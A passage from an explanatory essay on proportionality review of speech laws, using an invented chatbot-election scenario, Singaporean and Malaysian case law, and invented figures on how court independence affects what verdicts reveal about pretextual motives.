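In the invented election, suppose the electoral commission panics about chatbots giving wrong polling days and, with no hidden aim, forbids them to answer any question about the election. The minister who dislikes the chatbot Finch proposes a gentler rule that requires a chatbot to pass a short accuracy test before it answers questions about how to vote. An aide has told the minister that Finch's small developer can't switch off one topic without taking the whole service offline for two months. Larger companies can switch off a topic in an afternoon.

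| Step | Commission's ban (sincere) | Minister's test (pretextual) |
|---|---|---|
| Proper aim | Passes: it is meant to stop people from missing the vote | Passes: the stated aim is the same |
| Suitability | Passes: a silent chatbot can't give the wrong day | Passes: chatbots that pass the test should make fewer mistakes |
| No milder means | Fails: chatbots could send voters to the official polling page | Passes: companies had ignored a request to do that |
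| Fair balance | Fails: voters lose accurate answers about every candidate | Passes: a chatbot that fails loses only one topic |

The court would be right to strike down the commission's ban because it is far too broad, but a critic who took the judgment as proof that the commission wanted to silence chatbots would be raising a false alarm. The test misses the pretext behind the minister's rule. The judges compare the rule with the danger of voters getting the wrong polling day. That danger is real and the rule addresses it, so they have no reason to ask what the aide said. They might notice that the rule is hard on small developers, but most testing requirements are.

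Judges would be more likely to detect the pretext in a second review, of how officials applied the rule. Suppose Finch's developer asks for two months to separate the topics and offers to put a link to the official polling page above every answer in the meantime. The ministry refuses, though it gave a larger rival the same extension. The rule still passes, but the refusal fails at the third step, because the ministry's treatment of the rival shows that it considered a milder measure good enough. The judges could then ask the ministry to explain the difference. If the minister had refused everyone an extension, the judges would miss the pretext in this review too.

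### Courts that skip steps

Singapore's courts don't use the full proportionality test. In Chee Siok Chin v Minister for Home Affairs (2006), a High Court judge wrote that proportionality had never been part of Singapore law. In 2020, in a case brought by the activist Jolovan Wham, the Court of Appeal set out three questions for judges: whether a law restricts a right, whether Parliament considered the restriction necessary or expedient for a permitted purpose, and whether it objectively falls within that purpose. These questions cover the law's aim and, partly, whether the law serves that aim, but judges don't separately ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. In a challenge to POFMA, Singapore's online falsehoods law, the government therefore wouldn't have to explain why a press release wasn't enough.

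Singapore's and Malaysia's constitutions both allow speech restrictions that the legislature considers "necessary or expedient", so the constitutions don't explain this difference. Malaysian judges found the proportionality test in a separate guarantee of equality, which they read as a ban on arbitrary or excessive state action. But another article of Malaysia's constitution stops people from challenging a speech restriction on the ground that Parliament didn't think it necessary, a limit the Federal Court had to consider in Quah's case.

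Judges may also apply the full test leniently. They usually defer most on national security, because officials have intelligence that judges lack and a wrong decision could cost lives. That gives officials who need a pretext an incentive to cite national security. In the 2004 detention case, most of the House of Lords judges accepted the government's view that Britain faced an emergency, but they still checked whether the detention power fitted it. Judges don't need intelligence expertise to notice that a measure ignores half the suspects. In an AI case, they could accept that a model's weakness is dangerous and still ask why the order covered only one of several models that shared it.

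### How much a verdict is worth

A court's verdict is evidence about the government's motive only if the judges are willing to rule against the government. In the invented figures below, the independent court applies each step of the proportionality test strictly, the deferential court intervenes only in extreme cases, and the obedient court never intervenes.

| | Independent | Deferential | Obedient |
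|---|---|---|---|
| Pretextual restrictions struck down | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Sincere restrictions struck down | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Likelihood ratio when the court strikes one down | 3 | 5 | None |
| Likelihood ratio when the court upholds one | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1 |

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a restriction is a pretext should lower that to 33% if the independent court upholds it, but only to 48% if the deferential court does. Approval from the obedient court should not change the estimate. The deferential court rarely rules against the government, but when it does, the ruling is the strongest evidence of pretext in the table, because that court strikes down so few sincere measures.

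Judges can lose their independence without any change to the test they apply. In 1988, during a conflict between Malaysia's courts and Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad, the head of the judiciary, Salleh Abas, and two other Supreme Court judges lost their posts. The judges in Quah's case told the government that its charge was baseless, which is some evidence of independence. But a cautious court might have ruled the same way, because the ruling left the law in place and cleared a sympathetic defendant whose file prosecutors had already closed. A ruling that stopped prosecutors from pursuing a case they still wanted to win would be stronger evidence.
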